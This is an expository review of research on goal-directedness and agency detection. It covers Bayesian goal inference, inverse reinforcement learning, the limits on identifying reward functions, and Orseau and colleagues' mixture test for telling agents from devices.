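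Ngo had argued with Shimi about whether two systems that behave identically must be equally goal-directed. An infinite table listing a response to every situation could in theory copy an intelligent system's behaviour without doing any of its thinking. Ngo replied that nobody will ever be able to know that two general intelligences behave identically but think differently, so such cases should not shape the concept. He preferred the example of AlphaGo, which searches through many possible games before it moves. One of its networks, which evaluates positions, plays Go very well without any search. The two players would be hard to tell apart by watching them, but knowing which one searches helps to predict their moves in positions that nobody has seen yet.

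In practice, then, Ngo's and Shimi's views are fairly close. Both think that observers see only some of a system's behaviour, and that knowing the mechanism helps to predict the rest. They disagree about whether the mechanism is part of what goal-directedness is or only a means of detecting it. John Wentworth argued for the mechanism on the grounds that goal-directedness causes behaviour, so people's interest in a system's behaviour does not show that they should define goal-directedness by it.

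Shimi broadly accepted Xu's conjectures for systems that are competent enough and generalize well enough. He regarded mechanistically goal-directed systems as behaviourally goal-directed systems that have reached a certain level of competence. He suggested that, at that level, a simple model of the optimization may predict the system better than the intentional stance does. This would be a problem for the review's test of explainability, under which the advantage of explaining a system by its goals should grow with goal-directedness. However, the simple model would have to include the goal, so it may not be a real alternative to explaining the system by its goals.

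### Which distribution over goals?

Shimi also wrote that he could not make sense of Xu's "distribution over goals", and asked whether it was the prior over goals in some sort of Bayesian goal inference. He had come across that field nine months earlier, when a commenter called xuan replied to his post *Focus* (2020) and recommended a paper on inferring the goals of agents that plan with limited computing power. Shimi added the paper to the reading list for the review. Xu did not answer Shimi's question in the thread. As of June 2026, the forum's index of posts on goal directedness showed only one comment on Xu's post, Shimi's.

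The post's wording doesn't settle this. In the behavioural tree, the distribution is something we want when explaining behaviour, which suggests that it represents an observer's probabilities. But these could be from before or after the observer sees the behaviour. In the corridor, their entropy is 1 bit before the first step and 0.47 bits after it.

In conjecture 1b, Xu instead describes an agent that appears to have a goal "from a low-entropy distribution". This sounds more like a description of where the agent's goal comes from, such as a training process that usually produces one of a few goals. His questions under the same conjecture are about simple goals, as if low entropy meant simplicity. But low entropy and simplicity are also different properties, because a distribution with all its weight on one extremely complicated goal has zero entropy.

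### A classification from 1943

Xu's trees had a predecessor in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) made a distinction similar to Xu's between behaviouristic study, which relates an object's output to its input and ignores its structure, and functional study, which examines the object's internal organisation. They then classified behaviour by a series of conditions, each applied only to behaviour that had met the previous ones.

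| Class | Condition it adds | Example that goes no further |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The object supplies the energy for its output | A clock |
| Purposeful | An observer may interpret the behaviour as directed towards a goal | A snake striking at a frog |
| Guided by feedback | Signals from the goal correct the behaviour as it happens | An amoeba following a source |
| Predictive | The object extrapolates the goal's path | A cat running to where a mouse will be |

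A thrown stone isn't in the table because its energy comes from the thrower. A clock runs in an orderly way but doesn't work towards any particular final state. The snake's strike is too fast for its eyes to correct, whereas the amoeba responds to its source throughout its movement. Prediction is further divided into orders. The cat has to foresee only the mouse's path, but someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone.

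A goal in this scheme is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. Rosenblueth and colleagues do not consider a set of candidate goals or weight them, so the scheme contains nothing that could be a prior. They concede that "may be interpreted" is vague, and defend the idea of purpose by appealing to voluntary action. They say that people who decide to drink from a glass choose the purpose, not the individual muscle movements, and that this is a physiological fact rather than a matter of interpretation. This defence is odd in a paper about behaviouristic study because it relies on what happens inside the person.

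Rosenblueth and colleagues use their account of feedback to reason from behaviour to mechanism, much as Xu's conjectures would allow. A machine that chases a moving light may overshoot, overcorrect and swing ever more widely until it misses. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, show the same pattern when they lift a glass of water. The hand swings more and more as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore proposed that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

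They also acknowledge that their criteria are of different kinds and that other classifications are possible. Throwing a stone at a moving target, one of their own examples, requires prediction, but no signal from the target can correct the stone after its release. The snake's strike falls outside the feedback class for a similar reason. Prediction thus seems to require feedback only because the scheme classes predictive behavior as a kind of feedback behavior. The philosopher Richard Taylor criticized so much else in the paper that Rosenblueth and Wiener, in their reply, could find little or nothing in it that he had not criticized.

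### Degrees, groups and chains

These schemes are all called "levels", but they arrange different things. Sometimes a level is a degree of goal-directedness. In the discussion of *Focus*, Shimi asked Shah to clarify that he meant a spectrum rather than a yes-or-no condition. Dennett likewise saw "no magic moment" between a thermostat and a person. A thermostat's control mechanism could be connected to a water tank or a train and regulate the water or the speed just as well. Such reuse becomes harder as a system gains more ways of sensing and acting on the world, but it never suddenly becomes impossible. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) also places systems on a continuum, from simple dynamical systems to organisms and AI, but it proposes intervening in a system to test whether it has a mechanism that stores a goal or only appears to have a goal.

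Xu's trees group questions by similar themes, and he says that they do not divide each question completely into its parts. Many of the answers are matters of degree, such as how much optimization power a process exerts, but a question lower in a tree does not represent more goal-directedness than the one above it. For example, the behavioural tree includes a question about time horizon, but Xu denies that a long time horizon makes a system more goal-directed.

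The 1943 scheme is a chain in which each class presupposes the one before. Behaviour that is not purposeful cannot, by definition, belong to the feedback class, whereas a system can do well on one branch of Xu's tree and badly on the other. The chain orders its classes but doesn't measure the distance between them, so it gives no reason to think that an amoeba is halfway between a clock and a cat. A system far along the chain also need not be highly goal-directed. A thermostat connected to a heater reaches the third of the four classes because the room's temperature continually corrects its behaviour, yet Dennett uses it as an example of a system that barely has beliefs and desires.

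## Inferring the goals of an agent assumed to have one

The distribution over goals that Baker and colleagues use is plainly a prior, unlike the one in Mark Xu's trees. Their model of how people infer someone else's goals includes the observer's prior over goals as a separate term, so they could try different priors and check which best matched people's judgments.

In their example, a woman walking down the street suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically towards wherever she is going. She may have changed her mind about her destination. Or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and be hurrying to the next thing. Each explanation assumes a different kind of goal and corresponds to a different prior.

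### Planning in reverse

The calculation starts with an MDP of the scene, in this case a maze 17 squares wide and nine high. At each step the agent can move to any of the eight neighbouring squares or stay put, unless a wall blocks it. Until the agent reaches its goal, a diagonal move costs √2 and every other action, including staying put, costs 1.

The model then plans for each candidate goal by computing the expected cost of every action in every square. The softmax rule turns these costs into action probabilities, and Bayes' rule combines the probability of the observed moves under each goal with the prior. Strictly, the prior is P(goal | environment), because the candidates include only goals the agent could achieve in this maze.

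These probabilities describe the observer's uncertainty about the agent's goal. The agent has one goal at a time and, in the model, need not be uncertain about it.

The simplest prior allows only one fixed goal, so every detour counts as noise. The changing-goal prior adds a probability that the agent picks a new goal after any move. The subgoal prior adds a probability that the agent wants to pass through some other square on the way. Baker and colleagues also tested a shortcut that assumes the agent is heading for whatever it last moved towards. This is equivalent to the changing-goal prior with the probability of a change set to 1.

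In the corridor, the same four steps and the same choice model give very different probabilities for A, depending on how often the walker's goal can change. Suppose the walker goes left three times and then right. If its goal is fixed, the observer assigns A a probability of 0.99 and treats the last step as a probable mistake. If the walker instead has a 0.25 chance of choosing its goal afresh before each new step, with A and B equally likely, the probability that it is currently heading for A falls to 0.41. If it chooses afresh before every step, only the last step counts and the probability is 0.1.

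### The maze experiments

In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked places, A, B and C. Each animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each place was to be the goal. The most informative mazes had a wall with a gap that offered a shorter way to B. When the dot went round the wall instead, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even though the dot's most recent moves were equally consistent with both. The shortcut method didn't predict this because it uses only the latest move. If the dot then stepped towards B, people immediately rated B more likely, but A remained more likely under the fixed-goal prior. Only the changing-goal prior matched people's judgments well at both points.

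The second experiment showed people the whole path and then asked what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched up to four paths by the same dot and predicted whether, from a new starting place, it would take a direct route or one through a possible subgoal. They expected a subgoal if the dot had detoured through open space, but not if a wall explained the detour. The expectation was stronger when the dot's open-space detours passed through the same square from several starting places.

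The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's judgments, cross-validated so that a more flexible model gains nothing from overfitting.

| Prior over goals | Judging the current goal | Judging an earlier goal | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal that may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
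| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The figures are high, but the mazes were simple and all the participants came from one university's pool. The shortcut also did almost as well as the best prior in the first experiment, and the difference came from a small number of trials. No single prior did best in every experiment. Even the changing-goal prior needed a probability of change of 0.25 in the first experiment and 0.65 in the second, although the paths were the same. So people do not seem to use the same prior over goals for every task.

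Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose the kind of goal to look for as well as the goal itself. To test this, they computed the total probability of all the dots' paths under each prior, averaging over its goals. In every experiment, the prior that made the paths most probable also best matched people's judgments. In the third experiment, for example, the log probability was −236.5 under the prior with subgoals and −294.3 under the prior with changing goals.

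This is the same kind of total that appears in the evidence for agency, but all four models compared here assume a goal, including the shortcut, which is a special case of the changing-goal prior. The comparisons therefore could not have shown that a dot had no goal. The researchers knew this and were working on a further level to distinguish between intentional, merely animate and inanimate motion.

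### From places to reward functions

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a much larger set of goals than three marked places. They allow any assignment of rewards to states, up to some maximum reward size. For the maze above, with its 153 squares, a candidate goal would be a list of 153 numbers, and the prior would be a probability density over such lists. The choice model is again a softmax, in which an action's value is the reward the agent can expect if it takes the action and behaves optimally afterwards. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the agent's policy does not change over time and that the agent is trying to maximise its reward, so their method also presupposes a goal.

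With so many candidates, an observer has to choose the prior more carefully. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer who knows nothing. If most states probably don't matter, they suggest a Gaussian or Laplacian prior, which favours rewards close to zero. For planning problems, where a few goal states should have high rewards and the rest low ones, they propose a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range, although the version they write down is symmetrical and so makes high rewards as likely as low ones. In an adventure game, neighbouring states often have similar rewards, because it hardly matters whether a door is locked once the player has the treasure. For such problems they use a prior based on the Ising model from physics, which links the values of neighbouring points.

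They also proved that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, the single reward function returned by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 algorithm is the most probable one under a Laplacian prior. That algorithm involves no probabilities over rewards, so a method may depend on a prior over goals even if its description doesn't mention one.

Nobody can list every reward function, so Ramachandran and Amir sample them with a random walk that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The average of the samples estimates the mean reward function. An apprentice who is unsure what the expert wants loses the least value on average by acting optimally for that mean. On random MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states, this approach recovered rewards and policies substantially better than the 2000 algorithm.

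### Planners with limited foresight

A softmax agent knows the value of every action and occasionally chooses a worse one, whereas people more often go wrong because they did not think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann et al., 2020) models an agent that searches for a plan until it has used up a randomly drawn search budget, carries out the partial plan it has found, and then searches again. Each of the observer's hypotheses consists of a goal and a partial plan. The algorithm keeps a limited number of these hypotheses, extends them when the agent reaches the end of a plan, and reweights them as new observations arrive. Unlike most earlier methods, it doesn't need a complete plan for every possible goal in advance.

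In one test, an agent moved through a maze of locked doors, single-use keys and three coloured gems. It used its first key on a door that brought it closer to the blue gem, without noticing that it would need two more keys to get there, and got stuck. The algorithm still inferred that it wanted the blue gem. On another path, the agent turned back to fetch a key it had passed. People took this as a sign that it wanted the blue gem, but Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning still rated the yellow gem as more likely, because it models the agent as a softmax agent, which quite often undoes its own moves by accident.

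Over ten such paths, the algorithm's probabilities had a correlation of 0.89 with the average judgments of eight people, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. This was a pilot study, but it shows how much the inferred goals depend on the choice model, since both methods used the same gems and moves and differed in how they modeled an agent's mistakes.

### Goals as programs

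Zhi-Xuan and colleagues considered at most 20 goals at a time and acknowledged that the number of goals people pursue is easily infinite. They suggested writing goals as programs. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024), Davidson and colleagues did this for single-player games that people had invented, translating each into a program that scores a record of someone's behaviour. A game might award a point for every ball that lands in a bin, but only if the player first built a tower and left it standing. A program can express "first" and "left standing", which a list of rewards for places cannot do on its own.

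There are infinitely many such programs, so a prior must give some of them more weight than others. Equal probabilities above zero would add up to infinity. Davidson and colleagues learned a fitness function from the games in their collection and used it to generate new ones. When the new games came from regions of program space that also contained human games, evaluators could not tell them from human-made games. The fitness scores also predicted which games evaluators would find more fun and more human-like.

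To turn fitness scores into a prior, an observer would have to convert them into probabilities that fall fast enough with program length for their sum to be finite. The result would be a prior over the games people invent, which is the right prior for inferring the goal of someone playing an invented game. There is no reason to expect it to fit a thermostat or a trained neural network.

### Learned priors and learned choice models

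An observer can also learn a prior over an agent's goals from its past behavior. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, simulated pedestrians who walk to one of 24 places, have stable preferences, and sometimes wrongly believe that a place is closed. The place a pedestrian had visited most often on ten earlier walks was its destination 12.3% of the time, about three times the rate expected from random guessing. Bayesian inverse planning, using the visit frequencies from those ten walks as its prior, identified the destination 34.8% of the time halfway along the path and 93.1% of the time at the end.

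A neural network trained on the simulated walks and on the pedestrians' true beliefs and preferences scored 36.3% at the halfway point. Between 40% and 60% of the way, it stayed slightly ahead of inverse planning, which Doering and colleagues attribute to a better prior learned from context. A good prior helps most in the middle of a walk, when the steps still fit several destinations. But the lead is small for a test of 480 walks, and it disappears for pedestrians who were not in the training data, where inverse planning scores 40.4% at halfway and the network 36.1%. At the end of the path, the network scores only 55.6%.

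*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026), by contrast, learns the choice model. Its example is a person who always walks to the grocery store through a park to the north, although going east first would be just as quick. If that person leaves home heading east, an observer who assumes only efficient walking cannot tell whether they are going to the store or to work, but one who knows the habit will guess work. *GRAIL* learns one policy per goal from demonstrations and picks the goal whose policy best fits the new path. On tasks with such habits, it was almost always right, while a method that assumed reward-maximising behaviour scored only 0.3 to 0.5 out of 1. *GRAIL* uses no prior over goals, so in practice it treats all the candidates as equally likely.

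### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Even with unlimited observations and the correct choice model, an observer cannot distinguish some reward functions. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which ones in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann, they assume that the observer knows the choice model.

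One of their theorems covers the softmax agent. Take a finite MDP with known transition probabilities, a discount parameter γ between 0 and 1, and a known β. Let A*(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, minus the value of acting optimally straight away. The agent chooses a with probability proportional to exp(β × A*(s, a)). Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ then give the same policy if and only if some combination of these changes turns R₁ into R₂:

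- Potential shaping: R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the next state and Φ gives each state a number, with zero for terminal states.
- Redistribution: any change in the rewards for different next states that leaves the expected reward of each action in each state the same.

For example, suppose a short corridor consists, from left to right, of place A, square 1, square 2 and a wall, and the walk ends at A. One reward function gives a reward of 1 for arriving at A and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, let Φ be 1 on square 1 and 0.9 on square 2. Shaping then produces a function that gives no reward for reaching A but penalizes every attempt to move away from it.

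| Move | Reward for reaching A | Fine for moving away | Probability if β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square 1, left to A | 1 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Square 1, right to square 2 | 0 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| Square 2, left to square 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Square 2, right into the wall | 0 | −0.09 | 0.29 |

The two walkers take every step with the same probability, though it seems natural to say that one wants to get to A and the other only dislikes retreating. An observer who starts out thinking "reach A" three times as likely as "don't retreat" will still think so after a million steps. The data can raise or lower the combined probability of the two goals, but the prior alone determines their ratio. A walker that made no mistakes would reveal even less, since its steps would show only that moving away is worse, not how much worse.

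The ambiguity is harmless inside this corridor, where either function is enough to predict or copy the walker, but it matters when the environment changes. Suppose someone knocks through the right-hand wall so that a step right from square 2 leads directly to A. A walker that gets 1 for reaching A will take the new route because it is shorter. The other walker's choice depends on its reward for stepping from square 2 to A. That step was impossible before, so redistribution allows the reward to have any value. If it is −1, the walker will avoid the opening.

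Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that wherever an action's effects differ between the old environment and the new one, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can give that action any expected reward in the new one. The proof needs rewards that depend on the state an action leads to. Ramachandran and Amir's rewards depend only on the current state, which removes this freedom, but they assumed this about the agent rather than learning it from the agent's behaviour. Observing the agent in several environments reduces the ambiguity.

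### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

All these methods largely take the agent's beliefs about its environment as given. Baker and colleagues, for instance, assume that the agent can see the whole maze. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) drop this assumption in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. Their agent maximises expected utility according to its own causal model of the world, and the observer knows only that this model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the environment where the agent has been operating. They ask what the agent will do in a different environment.

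Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for five equally common types of patient. Two of the types have a certain level of blood pressure. Treatment 0 cures one of these and treatment 1 cures both. Each treatment cures one of the other three types. The AI must now treat patients who also take a drug that brings everyone to that level of blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the other three types respond at that level. If the AI believes that treatment 1 would then cure four of the five types and treatment 0 only one, it will choose treatment 1. But its past behaviour is equally consistent with a belief that treatment 0 would cure four types and treatment 1 two, in which case it will choose treatment 0.

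Bellot and colleagues calculate how far apart the AI's estimates could be. The two familiar types give treatment 1 an advantage of one patient in five, or 0.2. The other three could add anything from −0.6 to 0.6, so the total lies between −0.4 and 0.8. Without any observations, it could have been anywhere from −1 to 1. The behaviour narrows the range, but the range still includes zero, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

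If the new conditions were already common in the old environment, the range may exclude zero, and data from further environments can narrow it. But past behaviour rules out nothing if the AI learns that something has changed and nobody can specify how.

These figures assume that the observer knows the AI's utility function. Suppose instead that the AI has developed its own measure of health, and the observer knows only that it counts as healthy at least 90% of the patients who recover by the official measure. The range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer knows of no link between the two measures, the range is again −1 to 1.

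A Bayesian observer who put a prior on the AI's causal models as well as its goals would get a definite probability for each treatment. But the models at both ends of the range fit the AI's past behaviour equally well, so their relative probabilities would come entirely from the prior.

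## Testing whether a system is an agent or a device

An observer who assumes that a system has a goal cannot discover that it has none. Orseau and colleagues add the alternative that the system is a device. They describe a device by an input-output rule and an agent by the function it optimises. Every system can in principle be described in both ways, so they test which kind of description better accounts for what the system does.

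Three of Dennett's examples illustrate the idea. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, which a supposed goal of reaching the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network only reacts to the board, proposing moves without searching ahead, but even a purely reactive system like this can count as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is short and a mechanical description would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers.

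### The two mixtures

The test builds one mixture of devices and one of agents. If y stands for the system's actions and x for its observations, the mixtures are:

M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d × d(y | x)

M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u × π_u(y | x)

The first sum runs over devices. Each device d gives the observed actions some probability, and w_d is the device's prior weight. The second sum runs over utility functions, where π_u is the policy of an agent that optimises u and w_u is the prior weight of that goal. Orseau and colleagues consider devices and agents equally likely at the start, so the posterior probability that the system is an agent is:

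P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

The ratio M_g / M_d measures the evidence for agency, as in the corridor example, but the alternative to an agent is now a whole class of devices instead of a coin. If agents and devices have equal prior probability, a ratio of 3 gives a posterior probability of 0.75 for agency. With a prior of only 1% for agents, the same ratio gives a posterior of about 0.03.

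The weights w_u are a Bayesian prior over goals. Before the observer sees the system act, w_u is the probability that it has goal u, given that it is an agent. The same calculation gives a posterior for each goal, so it addresses both whether the system has a goal and which goal it has.

### Averaging over mistakes

If several actions are equally good, an ε-greedy agent divides the probability 1 − ε evenly among them and divides ε, the probability of a mistake, evenly among the rest. If the reward function is zero everywhere, all four moves are equally good, so it predicts each with probability 1/4, which is no better than guessing.

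Orseau and colleagues do not assume a value for ε. They treat all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely and average over them, which has an exact solution. Suppose each step offers n actions, of which one is best, and the system takes the best one on k of its T steps. The probability of its actions is then:

1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, k) × (n − 1)^(T − k)]

Here C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the T steps were good. With four possible moves, ten good steps in a row have a probability of 1/11, compared with about one in a million for random moves. With two mistakes among the ten, the probability falls to 1/4,455, which is still more than two hundred times the probability under random moves.

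The average over ε includes agents that nearly always err, which matters in the corridor because there are only two moves. Four steps left have a probability of 1/5 if the goal is A (four good steps) and also 1/5 if the goal is B (four mistakes). A coin would produce them with probability 1/16, so the evidence favors agency by a factor of 3.2, but the observer has learned nothing about which goal the walker has. Inferring the goal depended on assuming that the walker is usually competent, and a uniform prior over ε drops that assumption. The problem is much smaller when four moves are available at each step, because a mistaken agent has three wrong moves to choose from. Four steps left then have a probability of 1/5 under A and 1/405 under B.

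### Balloons in a gridworld

To try the test, Orseau and colleagues steered a triangle through a small maze with a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. The triangle could move up, down, left or right. The agent mixture had four goals, one for each balloon, each with a weight of 1/4. Reaching the goal's balloon gave a reward of 1. For each goal, the researchers solved an MDP whose states were the positions in the maze, as in inverse planning, to find the best moves from every position.

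A device receives much less information, only its last move and what lies directly ahead in that direction, which may be a wall, an empty square or a balloon of one of the four colours. This makes 24 possible contexts. A deterministic device assigns one of four moves to each context, so there are about 280 trillion such devices. Orseau and colleagues also allowed devices to act randomly, and averaged over all possible action probabilities in each context. The resulting mixture behaves like a simple learner. If the system has been in a context v times before and made a certain move m of those times, the mixture predicts that move with probability (m + 1)/(v + 4). Each move therefore starts at 1/4, and if the system keeps making the same move in that context, the probability of that move rises to 2/5 and then 3/6.

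The results are negative log likelihoods, −ln of the probability that each mixture gave to the moves, so lower is better. If two mixtures differ by one unit, the lower-scoring one gave the moves about 2.7 times the probability that the other did. The last column converts the differences into odds.

| Run | Device | Agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | About 290 million to 1 for a device |
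| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Detour to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | About 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | About 12 to 1 for a device |

The circular run lasted 25 steps. Assigning each move probability 1/4 would score 25 × ln 4 = 34.66, so the agent mixture did worse than random guessing.

On the detour, the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. Since a wrong move adds at most two steps, at least 15 of the 66 were mistakes. Yet this run is stronger evidence for agency than the direct one. Orseau and colleagues explain that the balloon was hard to reach, which made up for the mistakes. Evidence also accumulates with each step, so a long run can provide more than a short one. The posterior is therefore a poor measure of how goal-directed a system is. It is the probability that the system is an agent,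 which can be high even when the system pursues its goal badly.

Both mixtures predicted the 100-step random run worse than guessing, which would score 138.63. The test assumes that every system is either an agent or a device, so the posterior of 0.92 for a device means only that the device mixture predicted the moves less badly than the agent mixture.

The results also depend on which hypotheses each mixture contains. In a further run, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall. Orseau and colleagues remark that it seems to lose its agency once a simple rule describes it, though one may be tempted to say that it wants to avoid walls. Their agent mixture did not include the goal of avoiding walls, so the experiment did not test that explanation against the rule. The device mixture was limited too, since its devices could not detect a balloon from a distance or store a route, whereas the agents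 planned with a complete map.

A richer class of devices might be harder for the agent hypothesis to outperform. The method in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) generates small Python programs with internal states and weights them by how well they explain an agent's behaviour. In one example, a robot picks up a toy, which is consistent with both tidying the bedroom and taking toys to the chairs in the living room. Once the robot puts the toy on a chair, the method gives most of the weight to a script for bringing toys to chairs. That script is an input-output rule, but most people would describe it by its goal.

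### When the goal changes

In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. An agent with a fixed goal would have had to make many mistakes to take this path, whichever balloon it wanted. The agent mixture scored 92.14 and the device mixture 64.49, which gives odds of about a trillion to one in favor of a device.

Orseau and colleagues then let the goal change. They used a technique from *Context Tree Switching* (2011), a method for predicting sequences when the best model may change over time. After step t, the agent keeps its goal with probability t/(t + 1) and otherwise draws one afresh from the original prior. A new draw has a probability of 1/2 after the first step, 1/10 after the ninth and 1/100 after the ninety-ninth, unlike in Baker and colleagues' model, where the probability of a change is constant. (The exact average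 over ε does not combine well with this technique, so the researchers averaged over 50 evenly spaced values instead.)

With the switching prior, the agent mixture scored 30.30, which gives odds of about 700 trillion to one for an agent. The result reversed so sharply because one change of goal explains the second half of the path far better than a long series of mistakes. If the triangle changes its goal after 20 steps, the change adds ln 21 + ln 4 = 4.4 units to the score, while each wrong move adds 3.4 units when ε = 0.1.

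Allowing the goal to change does not bring back the triviality problem. An observer could explain any path by supposing that the goal changed before every step, but a change to a particular balloon after step t has probability 1/(4(t + 1)), which is less than the 1/4 probability of guessing the move. A system whose goal changes therefore counts as an agent only if the changes are rare.

The posterior over goals was less decisive than the posterior for agency. For much of the first leg, it excluded one balloon but did not distinguish among the others. After the turn, it concentrated on the green balloon only once the triangle had entered the middle corridor.

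### Solomonoff and speed priors

To make the test fully general, Orseau and colleagues consider every device that a computer program can describe. They combine the programs' predictions in a weighted average, or mixture, using the Solomonoff prior, which gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ. If a program of ℓ bits computes the rule the system follows, the mixture gives the system's actions at least 2^−ℓ times the probability that the rule gives them. The mixture therefore soon predicts almost as well as someone who knows the rule.

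But one of these programs is a general planner, which takes a utility function and outputs the actions that maximise it. If the planner is c bits long, an agent whose goal takes ℓ bits to describe is also a device of about ℓ + c bits. If goals also get the weight 2^−ℓ, M_d is at least 2^−c × M_g, so the evidence for agency can never exceed 2^c, however long the observer watches. For a planner of 20 bits, the limit would be about a million to one.

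A deterministic device can also pass for an agent, because this framework allows utility functions to depend on the system's own actions, so one can be chosen to fit the device. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, report the related result that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some combination of a goal and an environment. For example, the environment may be one in which the slightest departure from the policy makes success impossible. They call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and say that the test of agents against devices would need to overcome it.

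The theorem alone does not make the test fail, because a tailor-made goal may have very little weight, as each of the sixteen in the corridor did. McGregor and colleagues doubt that attributing such goals will often help explain a real agent, and acknowledge that their framework cannot rank one attribution above another. Under Solomonoff weights, however, a device's tailor-made goal takes only a fixed number of bits more to describe than the device itself. The evidence against agency is therefore also bounded, apart from a slowly growing penalty for not knowing ε, and the observer's predictions can keep improving without settling whether the system is an agent or a device.

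The two limits depend on the computer for which the programs are written. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that, in ordinary prediction, a suitable choice of computer can make almost any prediction follow from a short sequence, but the influence of that choice disappears as the sequence grows. The limits on the evidence remain however long the sequence gets, because the length of the planner stays the same.

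The choice of computer causes more trouble if the agents' beliefs also come from a Solomonoff prior. Orseau and colleagues mention this possibility, which they describe as inverting AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that an unlucky choice of computer can make AIXI misbehave drastically. Two observers who choose different computers could then expect very different behaviour from an agent with the same goal.

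The speed prior takes computing time into account. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) proposes a version in which a program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps has weight 2^−ℓ / t. A 20-bit program that needs 1,024 steps therefore has the same weight as a 30-bit program that needs one. Jürgen Schmidhuber's original speed prior is roughly 2^−2ℓ / t, which penalises length more heavily. Under a speed prior, a device that contains a planner loses weight for the time it spends planning, so it can no longer substitute for the agent with little penalty.

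This creates the opposite problem, because the agent mixture uses the optimal policy for each goal without penalizing the time it takes to compute. Orseau and colleagues warn that if any device can be represented as an agent, everything may look like one. To compensate, they suggest weighting goals by 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ, which reduces the weight of a 20-bit goal from about one in a million to about one in a trillion.

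They offer this only as an example of a correction, and it does not match the advantage it is meant to cancel. The goal "win at Go" is short but requires an enormous amount of planning, while "visit these forty squares in this order" is long and requires hardly any. The correction penalises the second goal far more, although the first benefits more from free planning. Penalising agents for their planning time at the same rate as devices would be a more natural remedy, but then an agent would differ from a device with a built-in planner only by the planner's c bits, and the limit of 2^c would apply again. Under these priors, strong evidence for agency seems to require an observer who penalises planning less than other computation.

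### Relative to which observer?

Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative, and describe the posterior as subjective because it reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. They suggest a prior that depends on how much the observer can compute. The two universal priors are extreme versions of this idea. The Solomonoff prior suits Dennett's Martians, who predict people from physics alone and have no reason to penalise computing time, while the speed prior fits people better.

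The Martians might therefore classify a person as a device. But if the shortest program for the person's behaviour consisted of a planner and a goal, the Martians' own description would still contain the goal. This supports Dennett's claim that the pattern is real whether or not an observer needs it for prediction. It also suggests that the label "agent" depends more on the observer than the goal does.

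The even prior between agents and devices matters least. Overturning the verdict on the circular run would require prior odds of almost 300 million to one in favor of an agent. The sets of hypotheses matter much more. Letting the goal change moved the agent mixture's score by nearly 62 units, a factor of more than 10^26, for the same path of the triangle.

This is close to what Abel and colleagues mean by a frame of reference. Their frame includes a principle for recognising meaningful goals, a boundary around the system, variables for deciding whether the system causes its own actions, and a standard for what counts as adapting. Orseau and colleagues set the boundary by assuming a clearly identified system with inputs and outputs. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that dependence on a frame makes agency a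 property of the perspective rather than the system. It instead proposes three ordered classes of information processing, with agency possible only in the highest. The objection is too strong for a test like this one, because the mixtures were held fixed and only the system's behaviour explains why the test gave different results for circling and for going straight to a balloon.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that anyone who probes for intentional behaviour will find it. This is a fair warning about measures that lack a serious rival hypothesis. But in the circular run, the researchers looked for agency and found overwhelming evidence against the four goals they tested. They could not rule out that another goal would have done better.

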